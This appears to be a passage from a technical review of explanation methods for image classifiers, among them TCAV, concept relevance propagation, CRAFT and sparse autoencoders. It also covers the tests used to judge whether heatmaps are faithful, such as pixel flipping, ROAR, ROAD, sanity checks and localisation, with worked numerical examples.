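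These results seem to conflict with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), which found that removing class-selective units hurt overall accuracy no more than removing other units. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of a specialised unit's importance. Ski resorts are one of 365 classes, so overall accuracy would barely change even if the network could no longer recognise them at all.

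### Concept sensitivity

Gradients can answer a related question without switching anything off. In TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, the user supplies a concept as a set of example images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for, say, striped images from those for random ones. The direction v at right angles to the boundary between the two sets is the concept vector. The sensitivity of class c to the concept is the directional derivative

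D = ∇S_c · v

with the gradient of the class score taken at that layer. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive.

Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5. This removed a misleading high score for "dotted" in photographs of zebras. However, the score reflects only the sign of a concept's effect on each image, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image gets the maximum score of 1.

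*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* tested TCAV on networks trained on photographs with captions that were sometimes wrong. Removing the captions showed how much each network had depended on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. Fifty online workers judged the networks' dependence on captions from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad heatmaps and were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

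Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade. This may explain why the classifier often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. TCAV can find such an explanation only if someone thinks of the concept and collects examples of it.

### Relevance through one unit

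Concept relevance propagation, described by Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, explains a class score through the network's own units. It sends relevance back from the score using the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every unit to zero except the one under study, then continues to the pixels. For example, the resulting heatmap can show which pixels contributed to a "dog" score through a unit that responds to fur. The sum of the heatmap measures how much that unit contributed. To show what the unit stands for, the method selects the photographs in which the unit was most relevant to a class, which aren't always those that activate it most.

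This method showed that a VGG-16 was using watermarks as a shortcut. The heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a watermark, and filter 361 was among the units responsible. The filter also helped the network recognise mosquito nets, can openers and other objects whose photographs carried similar watermarks. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 most relevant filters one after another, they found that the watermark had helped the classifier but wasn't decisive for the correct label. Deleting filter 361 could harm other classifications, because the network also used it to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web.

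Relevance can also distinguish between units with similar feature maps. Several such filters responded to buttons and keys. For the class "remote control", the filters for round buttons had positive relevance and one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed.

In a user study, people had to decide whether a black border around the image had affected a classifier. With concept relevance propagation, they were right in 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of the cases where it hadn't, compared with 74.9% and 52.6% with Grad-CAM. The task was easier than discovering an unknown fault, because participants knew what to look for.

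Duplicate evidence also makes hidden units harder to explain. Suppose the three inputs of the test function min(1, x1 + x2) are hidden units, all with an activation of 1. The gradient is zero for every unit, so TCAV detects no sensitivity in any direction. Switching off either of the first two units alone doesn't change the score, but switching off both lowers it from 1 to 0. Bau and colleagues ranked units by their individual effects, which could miss a unit that has a substitute.

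### Why one unit responds to several things

Network Dissection gives each unit the label that fits it best, but the unit may respond to other things too. In 2017, Bau and colleagues showed one GoogLeNet unit that responded to both horses and dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. Sometimes the things a unit responds to share a visual pattern. Watermark letters, whiskers and spider threads, for example, all consist of thin pale lines. Other combinations, such as mobile phones and rulers, are harder to explain this way.

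The usual explanation is superposition. A layer may represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, a particular combination of activations. Two units can represent three concepts like this:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (0, 1)
- bird: (0.7, 0.7)

The first unit responds to cats and birds, and the second to cars and birds, so neither can be labelled with a single concept. Their activations together still distinguish cats, cars and birds as long as these rarely appear in the same image, because a faint cat next to a faint car would produce the same activations as a bird.

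If concepts are directions, researchers do not have to study units one at a time. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) therefore defines a "unit" as any single number calculated from the input, including a TCAV direction or a weighted sum of neurons. It is hard to find the right directions without already knowing the concepts.

### Factorising activations with CRAFT

CRAFT finds directions by splitting a table of activations into a few recurring patterns. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, collect photographs that the network assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong, and cut them into crops. They record each crop's activations, averaged over positions, as one row of a table A. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers:

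A ≈ U·Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Suppose three crops have activations of (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2) across three units. Two concepts, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), reproduce these activations exactly, because the third crop's activations are the sum of the first two. The middle unit responds to both concepts, but the factorisation separates them. To explain a concept to a person, CRAFT shows the crops that contain the most of it.

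If the crops for a concept still look mixed, CRAFT takes the 10% in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the sub-concepts.

Gradients become noisier further from the output, so Fel and colleagues measure importance by perturbation instead of by TCAV's derivative. They vary the amounts of the concepts and calculate total Sobol indices. A concept's index is its share of the variation in the output, including variation it causes jointly with other concepts. If the test function's three inputs are concepts that switch on and off at random, the indices are 2/3, 2/3 and 0. They add up to more than 1 because the first two both include the joint effect. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that Sobol indices ranked concepts better in deletion and insertion tests on more than 100,000 images.

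CRAFT can also draw a heatmap for each concept. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap showed only which parts of the image contributed to that label. CRAFT found two main concepts, dirt and ski trousers, both common in photographs of people with shovels. People named the concepts by looking at the crops, so "ski trousers" is an interpretation of the direction.

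### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT typically finds a handful of concepts for one class. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands for a whole layer. It is a small network that rewrites the layer's activations v as a longer list of features φ, most of them zero, and then reconstructs v from the list:

φ = ReLU(W_enc(v − b)), v̂ = W_dec φ + b

Training minimises ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ|φ_i|. The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many features. Some versions instead keep only the K largest features. In the two-unit example, the autoencoder could reconstruct (0.7, 0.7) as 0.7 of "cat" plus 0.7 of "car", which makes Σ|φ_i| equal to 1.4, or as one "bird", which makes it 1. Training would favour the bird, even if the photograph contained a faint cat and a faint car.

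Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on the image-and-text transformer CLIP. They scored each neuron and autoencoder feature by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activated it strongly. A score of 1 means the images that activate it strongly are practically alike. In each of the five layers they tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01. With one standard type of autoencoder, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when there were as many features as neurons, and 1.00 when there were 64 times as many.

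These figures describe only the best feature in each layer, and a longer list of features is more likely to include a very good one. The score also favours sparse features, which give no weight to most images, while an ordinary neuron gives some weight to nearly all of them. However, when 71 people compared sets of images, the majority judged the higher-scoring set more focused in 79.0% of cases. Their agreement with the score rose from 55.7% when the two sets had nearly equal scores to 93.5% when the scores were very different.

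Pach and colleagues also changed single features inside the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Changing a feature could add a concept to LLaVA's answers or suppress it, so the features affect the model's output as well as correlating with certain images.

### A concept model from Saarbrücken

A team at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics built a full vision model around such features. idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) reports that the team presented it at a leading visual computing conference in September 2026. *CFM* (concept foundation model) by Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to every image patch in CLIP. The autoencoder has 8,192 concepts, of which about 12 are active in each patch. A concept's activity across the patches forms its heatmap.

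The autoencoder must reconstruct the activations from its first few features alone, then from larger and larger groups. This pushes broad concepts to the front of the list and details to the back. The program finds parent concepts by measuring what share of a concept's total activation falls on patches where another concept is also active. If "turtle shell" has activations of 2, 1 and 1 on three patches and "turtle" is active on the first two, the share is 3/4. If that share is above a set threshold, "turtle" becomes the parent of "turtle shell". To name a concept, the program adds the directions of its parents to its own direction and picks the word whose CLIP text vector is closest to the result.

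A classifier that used only the concepts was nearly as accurate as one that used CLIP's own activations:

| Task | Ordinary features | CFM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| Places365, accuracy | 55.1% | 55.4% |
| Labelling image regions, average overlap | 41.4% | 41.3% |

For the last row, the ordinary features came from CLIP-DINOiser, a version of CLIP in which patches with similar content share their features.

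Five people rated each of about 1,000 concepts, and they found more than half mostly or completely consistent. The heatmaps also look tidy because CFM smooths CLIP's patches as CLIP-DINOiser does, using similarities from another network, DINO, so some of the neat outlines may come from DINO instead of CLIP. The explanations apply to the new classifier built on the concepts. Someone who wants to know why an existing classifier made a mistake would have to replace it first, and the replacement might not make the same mistake.

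### Objections to concept directions

The list of concepts depends on how many the user asks for. When Wittenmayer and colleagues increased the number from about 4,000 to 16,000, ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.2% to 78.6%, but a measure of how consistently each concept marked the same kind of region fell from 0.488 to 0.418. Neither list is obviously the network's own set of concepts. The concepts' names are less certain than their directions, and Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that naming needs improvement.

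Another objection is that some visual concepts may not be single directions. The angle of a line, for instance, varies continuously, and a network could represent it as a position on a circle. An autoencoder that allows only a few active features would have to cover the circle with many features, each for a narrow range of angles, so no single feature would represent angle in general. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) attributes this splitting to the assumption that features are independent. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) proposes selecting features in blocks, so that several directions together can represent one varying concept.

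## Tests of whether a heatmap reflects the network

Researchers can test a claim about a hidden unit by switching the unit off. The nearest equivalent for a heatmap is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and see how far the class score falls. Other tests scramble the network's weights to see whether the heatmap changes, compare the heatmap with the outline of the object, or use artificial images for which researchers know the right answer. These tests often rank the same heatmap methods differently.

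### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues first tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on images with only two pixel values, by flipping the most relevant pixels from one value to the other. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by heatmap value and filled them with random colours, starting with the most relevant. The measure is the average fall in the score over L steps:

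AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x₀) − f(x_k)], for k = 0 to L

Here x₀ is the original image and x_k is the image with k squares replaced. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher value indicates a better heatmap. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, and averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three data sets. They used random colours so that a region would count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score.

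LRP came first on all three data sets and DeconvNet second. Plain gradients came last, and on SUN397, a collection of scenes, they did worse than a random ranking. The classifier was trained on a different collection, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its derivatives were unreliable on images unlike those in its training data.

The team included several of LRP's inventors. They argue that the test doesn't favour LRP, because it doesn't use the rule that relevance must add up to the score. However, one of the LRP settings they tried had a very small ε, which makes LRP nearly the same as gradient times input in a ReLU network. Some of LRP's lead over plain gradients may therefore come from multiplying by the input.

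### Deletion and insertion

The deletion score that Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE is the area under the curve instead of over it. Suppose a program removes an image in thirds, following the ranking of one heatmap, and the class probability goes from 1 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The area is the average height of the curve over each third:

(0.7 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.33

With a second heatmap, the probability falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.5 and then 0, and the area is (0.95 + 0.7 + 0.25)/3 = 0.63. The first heatmap is better because it ranks the important third higher. It also has the better AOPC, 0.63 compared with 0.40 for the second.

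Insertion adds the pixels back in the same order. The test function min(1, x1 + x2) shows why it helps to have both scores. At (1, 1, 1), with black for removed pixels, three possible rankings give these areas:

| Ranking of the pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Deletion can't distinguish the second ranking from the third, which puts the irrelevant pixel first, because the score stays at 1 until both useful pixels are removed. Insertion can't distinguish the first from the second, because one useful pixel is enough to raise the score to 1. Both scores also depend only on the order of the pixels. A heatmap of (0.5, 0.49, 0) gets the same scores as one of (0.5, 0.49, 0.48), although the second gives the irrelevant pixel almost as much credit as the useful ones.

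A removal test also favours methods that alter the image in the same way as the test. Jain and colleagues found that black patches can push a network towards unrelated classes such as "maze". If a black patch over the sky does this to a photograph of a dog, an occlusion map made with black patches will mark the sky as important. A deletion test that blacks out pixels will confirm this, because the "dog" score falls for the same reason. If the test blurred the sky instead, the score might not change at all. The RISE scores have a similar weakness, since RISE builds its heatmaps from masked images and the test also masks images.

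### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the fall in accuracy occurs because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

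Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of each image's pixels with the average colour, and make further copies of the data set with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered data set and measure their accuracy.

If a heatmap is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly, because a new network trained on the altered images can't recover the lost information. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of making heatmaps on three data sets, training five networks for each case and 1,350 in all. They also included a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the classifier.

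Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients were no better than the random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse than a single heatmap from the method it averaged. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

It isn't obvious why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad should give better explanations. Suppose one pixel's derivative is 3 in half the noisy copies and −3 in the other half, while another pixel's is always 1. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 9 and 0. VarGrad came out near the top of the test even though it can't explain a classifier that is just a weighted sum of the pixels. The derivatives of such a linear classifier never change, so VarGrad gives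 every pixel zero.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the heatmaps explain. It can learn to use evidence the original ignored. Also, if evidence is duplicated, accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. They recommend looking for sudden drops in accuracy across removal levels.

An experiment on artificial data showed that ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, catches one kind of error that removal without retraining misses. Only four of the 16 features were informative, and the features were ranked in the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until the 12 useless features had been removed.

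### ROAD and the advantage of blurry maps

The shape of the removed area can itself give the class away. If a heatmap traces a bird exactly, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a grey patch in the shape of a bird, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the patch. ROAD (remove and debias) makes the removed area harder to see by blending it with its surroundings and adding a little noise. It also needs no retraining. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, use this form of the score:

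ROAD = average over k of [f(image without the least important k) − f(image without the most important k)]

with k set to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. A random heatmap scores about zero, because it makes no difference which end of a random ranking the program removes first.

ROAR and ROAD both seem to reward blurry heatmaps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered heatmaps with operations that used neither the network nor the data. Such operations can't add information about the network, according to a theorem called the data processing inequality, yet they often improved the ROAR score. The paper traced this to a bias toward spatially blurry masks, which it found on three data sets and also saw in ROAD.

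Pixel-removal tests may favour smooth heatmaps, whether or not the heatmaps mark the right pixels, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. When a test removes scattered pixels, the network can infer what was there from their neighbours. It cannot do this when the test removes a solid patch, as happens with a smooth heatmap.

Two earlier ROAR comparisons on CIFAR-10 fit this account. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did little to reduce accuracy until 70% were gone. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did much better, and slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they smoothed the InputIBA heatmaps, its scores matched those of the other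 two. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found Grad-CAM among the best methods and Integrated Gradients weak, and took this as a sign that satisfying axioms such as completeness doesn't guarantee a good heatmap. If ROAR favours smooth maps, the result supports that conclusion less strongly.

### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses two tests that change the network instead of the image. If removing everything the network learned leaves a heatmap unchanged, the heatmap can't be explaining what the network learned.

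The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, from the class scores down to the first layer. After each step, it compares a new heatmap with the original. The paper also randomises each layer separately while keeping the trained weights in the others.

In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. This network does no better than chance on new images. A heatmap for it should look different from one for a network trained on the true labels.

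"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares heatmaps by their rank correlation, calculated both with and without the signs of the attributions. It also uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness and pattern patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. The networks tested were an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and small networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

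Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had become random. The rank correlation stayed high when it was computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, and a random gradient multiplied by a picture of a bird still looks like a bird. Mohamed and colleagues' 2022 review lists Integrated Gradients as failing both tests, which is harsher than the original result.

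### Does Integrated Gradients ignore the weights?

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, disputed the evidence in an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). That paper had reported a rank correlation near 1 between maps from trained and random networks on handwritten digits. But nearly 80% of the pixels in such an image are black, and with a black baseline they get an attribution of zero whatever the network's weights. These shared zeros raise the correlation when the maps are compared by absolute value. In a simulation with two lists of random positive numbers, setting half the entries to zero in the same positions raised the correlation above 0.8.

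When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that weren't black, the correlation fell to about 0.4. They got almost the same figure, 0.424, by multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, so the remaining correlation came from the image. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero. They also pointed out that the attributions in a randomised network add up to almost zero, which a viewer can't see because the software rescales every map to the same brightness.

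Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input. The maps for an Inception network looked random by the third step of the randomisation, and their structural similarity to the original maps was about half that of maps made with the multiplication.

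The claim that Integrated Gradients doesn't depend on the learned weights is therefore wrong. But its maps can still mislead viewers, because a map that shows only the size of each attribution can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without the multiplication, and Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions separately.

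### Does guided backpropagation?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can determine the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the map for a random network may highlight the digit, as the map for a trained network should. The two maps will then be alike even if the method works perfectly.

They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer differs from the most obvious object. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the part that mattered for each trained network, and its maps for random networks looked different. Plain gradients did equally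 well.

The evidence is mostly example pictures, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on the network's weights. The maps still don't explain why a network favours one class over another. The method largely reconstructs the input image, so its maps for two classes in the same network are nearly the same. For example, if a filter has learned not to respond to baboons, the baboon will be missing from the maps for every class.

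### Noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, question whether a method is better if its heatmap changes more when the network is randomised. Guided backpropagation and LRP do poorly on this test, but both clearly outperformed gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a removal test that replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies.

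They give two reasons. First, noise gets an excellent score. Structural similarity contains the covariance between two heatmaps, which is zero on average if the heatmaps are unrelated. That part of the measure is then only

C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps and C₂ is a small constant. A program that ignores the network and draws random dots would therefore pass almost perfectly. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so some of their success may have the same cause.

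Second, randomising a network's top layers doesn't change how the lower layers respond to an image. If the lower layers never respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the score before or after randomisation, and a faithful heatmap should leave it blank both times. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups with the same number of inputs, one group ten times as strong as the other. By a theorem from Binder and colleagues, the chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong group is at most about 3%. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry the signal around a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a heatmap that changed completely would have been wrong.

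Binder and colleagues, who include some of LRP's inventors, conclude that the test should only be used to check whether the weights have any effect on the heatmap, not to rank the methods that pass. Their removal test also has a weakness. Guided backpropagation draws edges, and blurring the places with the most edges damages almost any photograph, so a good removal score for this method doesn't show that the edges were evidence for the class. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that different ways of altering a region give different results.

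A heatmap can also change too easily. Mohamed and colleagues review several studies in which researchers substantially changed heatmaps while the network's predictions stayed the same or nearly the same.

### Pointing at the object

Localisation tests compare the heatmap with a box or outline drawn by hand around the object. The pointing game counts how often the heatmap's highest point falls inside that region. Other tests measure the share of the attribution inside it, or fit a box to the bright part of the heatmap and calculate its overlap with the hand-drawn box.

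Mohamed and colleagues collected results for GoogLeNet on the ImageNet validation photographs, from papers published before 2019. For each heatmap, a program kept the area holding 95% of the attribution and drew the smallest box around it. The box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was above 0.5.

| Method | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Trained mask network (Dabkowski and Gal) | 36.9% |
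| Plain gradients | 41.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0% |
| Optimised mask (Fong and Vedaldi) | 43.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 47.5% |
| CAM | 48.1% |
| Occlusion | 48.6% |
| LRP | 57.8% |

These figures are mainly of historical interest. Plain gradients scored better than Grad-CAM here, although Grad-CAM did better in the paper that introduced it, which used another network and a different rule for drawing the box. LRP, which had come first in the pixel-flipping test, came last. The leading method was trained to draw masks. Guided backpropagation scored close to plain gradients even though its heatmaps barely depend on the class being explained.

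A faithful heatmap can fail a localisation test if the network relies on only part of the object or on something outside it. If a network recognises a dog by its face, and a box around the face covers a fifth of the box around the dog, the overlap is 0.2 and the heatmap fails the overlap test, though it would pass the pointing game. Samek and colleagues note that highlighting the whole of a handwritten 3 doesn't explain why it isn't an 8, because the decisive evidence is the gap on the left, where there is no ink. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour has a small cross at the bottom. A network would learn to look for the cross, and a heatmap that revealed this would score badly on a localisation test.

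The pointing game is also easy when the object is in the middle of the photograph. Pointing at the centre of every image scored high on one of the collections that Fong and colleagues used.

### Images with a known answer

Artificial images avoid some of these problems because their makers decide what a classifier can use. FunnyBirds is a collection of computer-generated birds whose parts researchers can remove one by one. Its score averages measures of whether the heatmap covers the parts needed for the classification, whether the importance it assigns to each part matches the change in output when that part is removed, and whether it picks out the right parts when the user asks about another class.

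Domeniconi and colleagues used FunnyBirds and a new image collection to evaluate tests of heatmaps. Each image in the new collection shows a filled or empty circle, square or triangle on a background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds can't help a classifier because they are equally common for all six classes. The networks were about 99% accurate, so they must have used the shapes.

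Researchers made heatmaps with ten methods and checked which scores agreed with the known answers. Average Drop, a popular score, agreed least. It multiplies the photograph by the heatmap and measures how much confidence the network loses. A heatmap of all ones therefore gets a perfect result, because it leaves the photograph unchanged.

ADCC, a later score, was meant to prevent this by combining Average Drop with two others. Complexity is the average brightness of the heatmap. Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap and a new one made from the masked photograph. Domeniconi and colleagues fooled ADCC with a heatmap that is 0.5 almost everywhere, which merely darkens the photograph. Suppose the network still recognises the dark version with no loss of confidence, and the method produces the same grey map again. The three parts are then 1, 0.5 and 1, and their harmonic mean is

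3/(1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.75

which is a good score for a useless picture. Their replacement, ARCC, uses ROAD in place of Average Drop. If the grey map has a ROAD score of 0.05, ARCC falls to 3/(20 + 2 + 1) = 0.13. ARCC agreed best with the known answers on the shapes, and about as well as ROAD alone on FunnyBirds. The paper also introduces a heatmap method, RefineCAM, which does best by ARCC, but a method and a score from the same team need testing by others.

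Even here, the correct answer is partly an assumption. The heatmap for a square is scored against the whole square, but a network could tell squares from circles by a single corner. A heatmap that marked only that corner would be faithful to the network but would still get a lower score.

### The watermark study

A well-known 2019 demonstration used LRP to show that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether the heatmap highlighted the watermark because the classifier used it or only because watermarks stand out.

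One test used three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to distinguish them. In the second, half of each had one, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 on similar photographs to 0.79 when the watermark was uninformative.

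The team then made heatmaps for test photographs with and without the watermark, using DeconvNet, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. They measured the average attribution in the watermarked area relative to the whole image. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether training had made the watermark a useful or useless clue explained only 2% to 3%.

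An edge filter produced much the same pictures, and the highest values came from networks trained on images without watermarks. A user who saw the watermark highlighted in a heatmap would therefore learn very little about whether the classifier relied on it.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the encoding of brightness, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark. The images contained the same information and the classifiers were equally accurate, but Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network. These methods multiply by the input or do something close to it, and a bright watermark now had small values. DeconvNet and the alpha-beta version of LRP still highlighted the watermark.

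The study is limited because Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, a choice that had made Integrated Gradients look insensitive to random weights, and didn't test Grad-CAM or any method that covers parts of the image. Attribution to an uninformative watermark also isn't always a mistake, because a network may have to use the watermark to subtract it from the fur underneath, as with the distractor in Kindermans and colleagues' example. Watermarks also seem to have affected the output of the networks trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test photographs had one.

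None of this helps someone searching for a shortcut to tell a useful clue from a harmless mark. That requires a further experiment, such as removing the watermark and checking whether the predictions change, or switching off the responsible filters, as Achtibat and colleagues did.

### AGOP, and scores that disagree

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tested a new kind of heatmap on images with known answers. AGOP stands for average gradient outer product. The method uses only its diagonal, which for each pixel j is the average squared derivative over the n training images:

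d_j = (1/n) · Σ_s (∂f/∂x_j at image s)²

AGOP-Global shows these averages, so the heatmap is the same for every photograph. AGOP-Weighted multiplies the size of the current image's gradient by √(d_j/max d), which suppresses pixels that rarely matter.

Suppose the training images have random pixel values between 0 and 1. The test function's gradient is then (1, 1, 0) for half of them and zero for the rest, so AGOP-Global gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). But AGOP-Weighted gives (0, 0, 0) at (1, 1, 1), because it multiplies the gradient, which is zero there.

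The first benchmark, XAI-TRIS, has images of 8 by 8 pixels in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. In the linear task, the shape brightens fixed pixels. In the multiplicative task, it multiplies the background at fixed pixels. In the third task, its position and rotation vary between images. The table gives the average overlap between the heatmap and the shape.

| Method | Linear | Multiplicative | Moving shape |
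|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| Plain gradients | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.098 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 |
| AGOP-Global | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 |

No method did best on every task. AGOP-Global did well when the shape stayed in one place, because averaging over the training images revealed its position, but failed when the shape moved. In a fourth task, the class depended on an exclusive-or of the shape's pixels, and every method failed. Grad-CAM did poorly mostly because the images were so small that it had a grid of only 3 by 3 positions. The network had just 234 parameters, so the ranking may not hold for large classifiers.

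On the multiplicative task, heatmaps from Integrated Gradients overlapped the shape less than random heatmaps did, but their deletion score of 0.460 was much better than random (0.547) and close to the best (0.453). Someone who used only the deletion score would have judged them good explanations.

The scores also conflict on more realistic images. Katakam trained a ResNet-18 on computer-generated scenes from the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, to identify whether metal or rubber objects dominate. A correct heatmap should highlight all the objects in the scene.

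| Method | Highest point on an object | Overlap with the objects | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.158 | 0.130 | 0.479 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.290 | 0.109 | 0.479 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.108 | 0.179 | 0.482 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.002 | 0.129 | 0.548 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.204 | 0.129 | 0.480 |
| AGOP-Global | 0.000 | 0.149 | 0.479 |

Integrated Gradients is the best method in the first column, the worst in the second and level with random in the third. AGOP-Global covers the objects better than Integrated Gradients, but its highest point never falls on one. Toolkits such as Quantus, which Mohamed and colleagues mention, can calculate many scores at once, but the user still has to decide which ones matter. The pointing game suits a user who wants to see one piece of evidence, but overlap is more suitable if they need all of it. Neither score can show that the network used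 what the heatmap marked. The deletion score is meant to show this, but on these scenes it barely separates most of the methods from chance.

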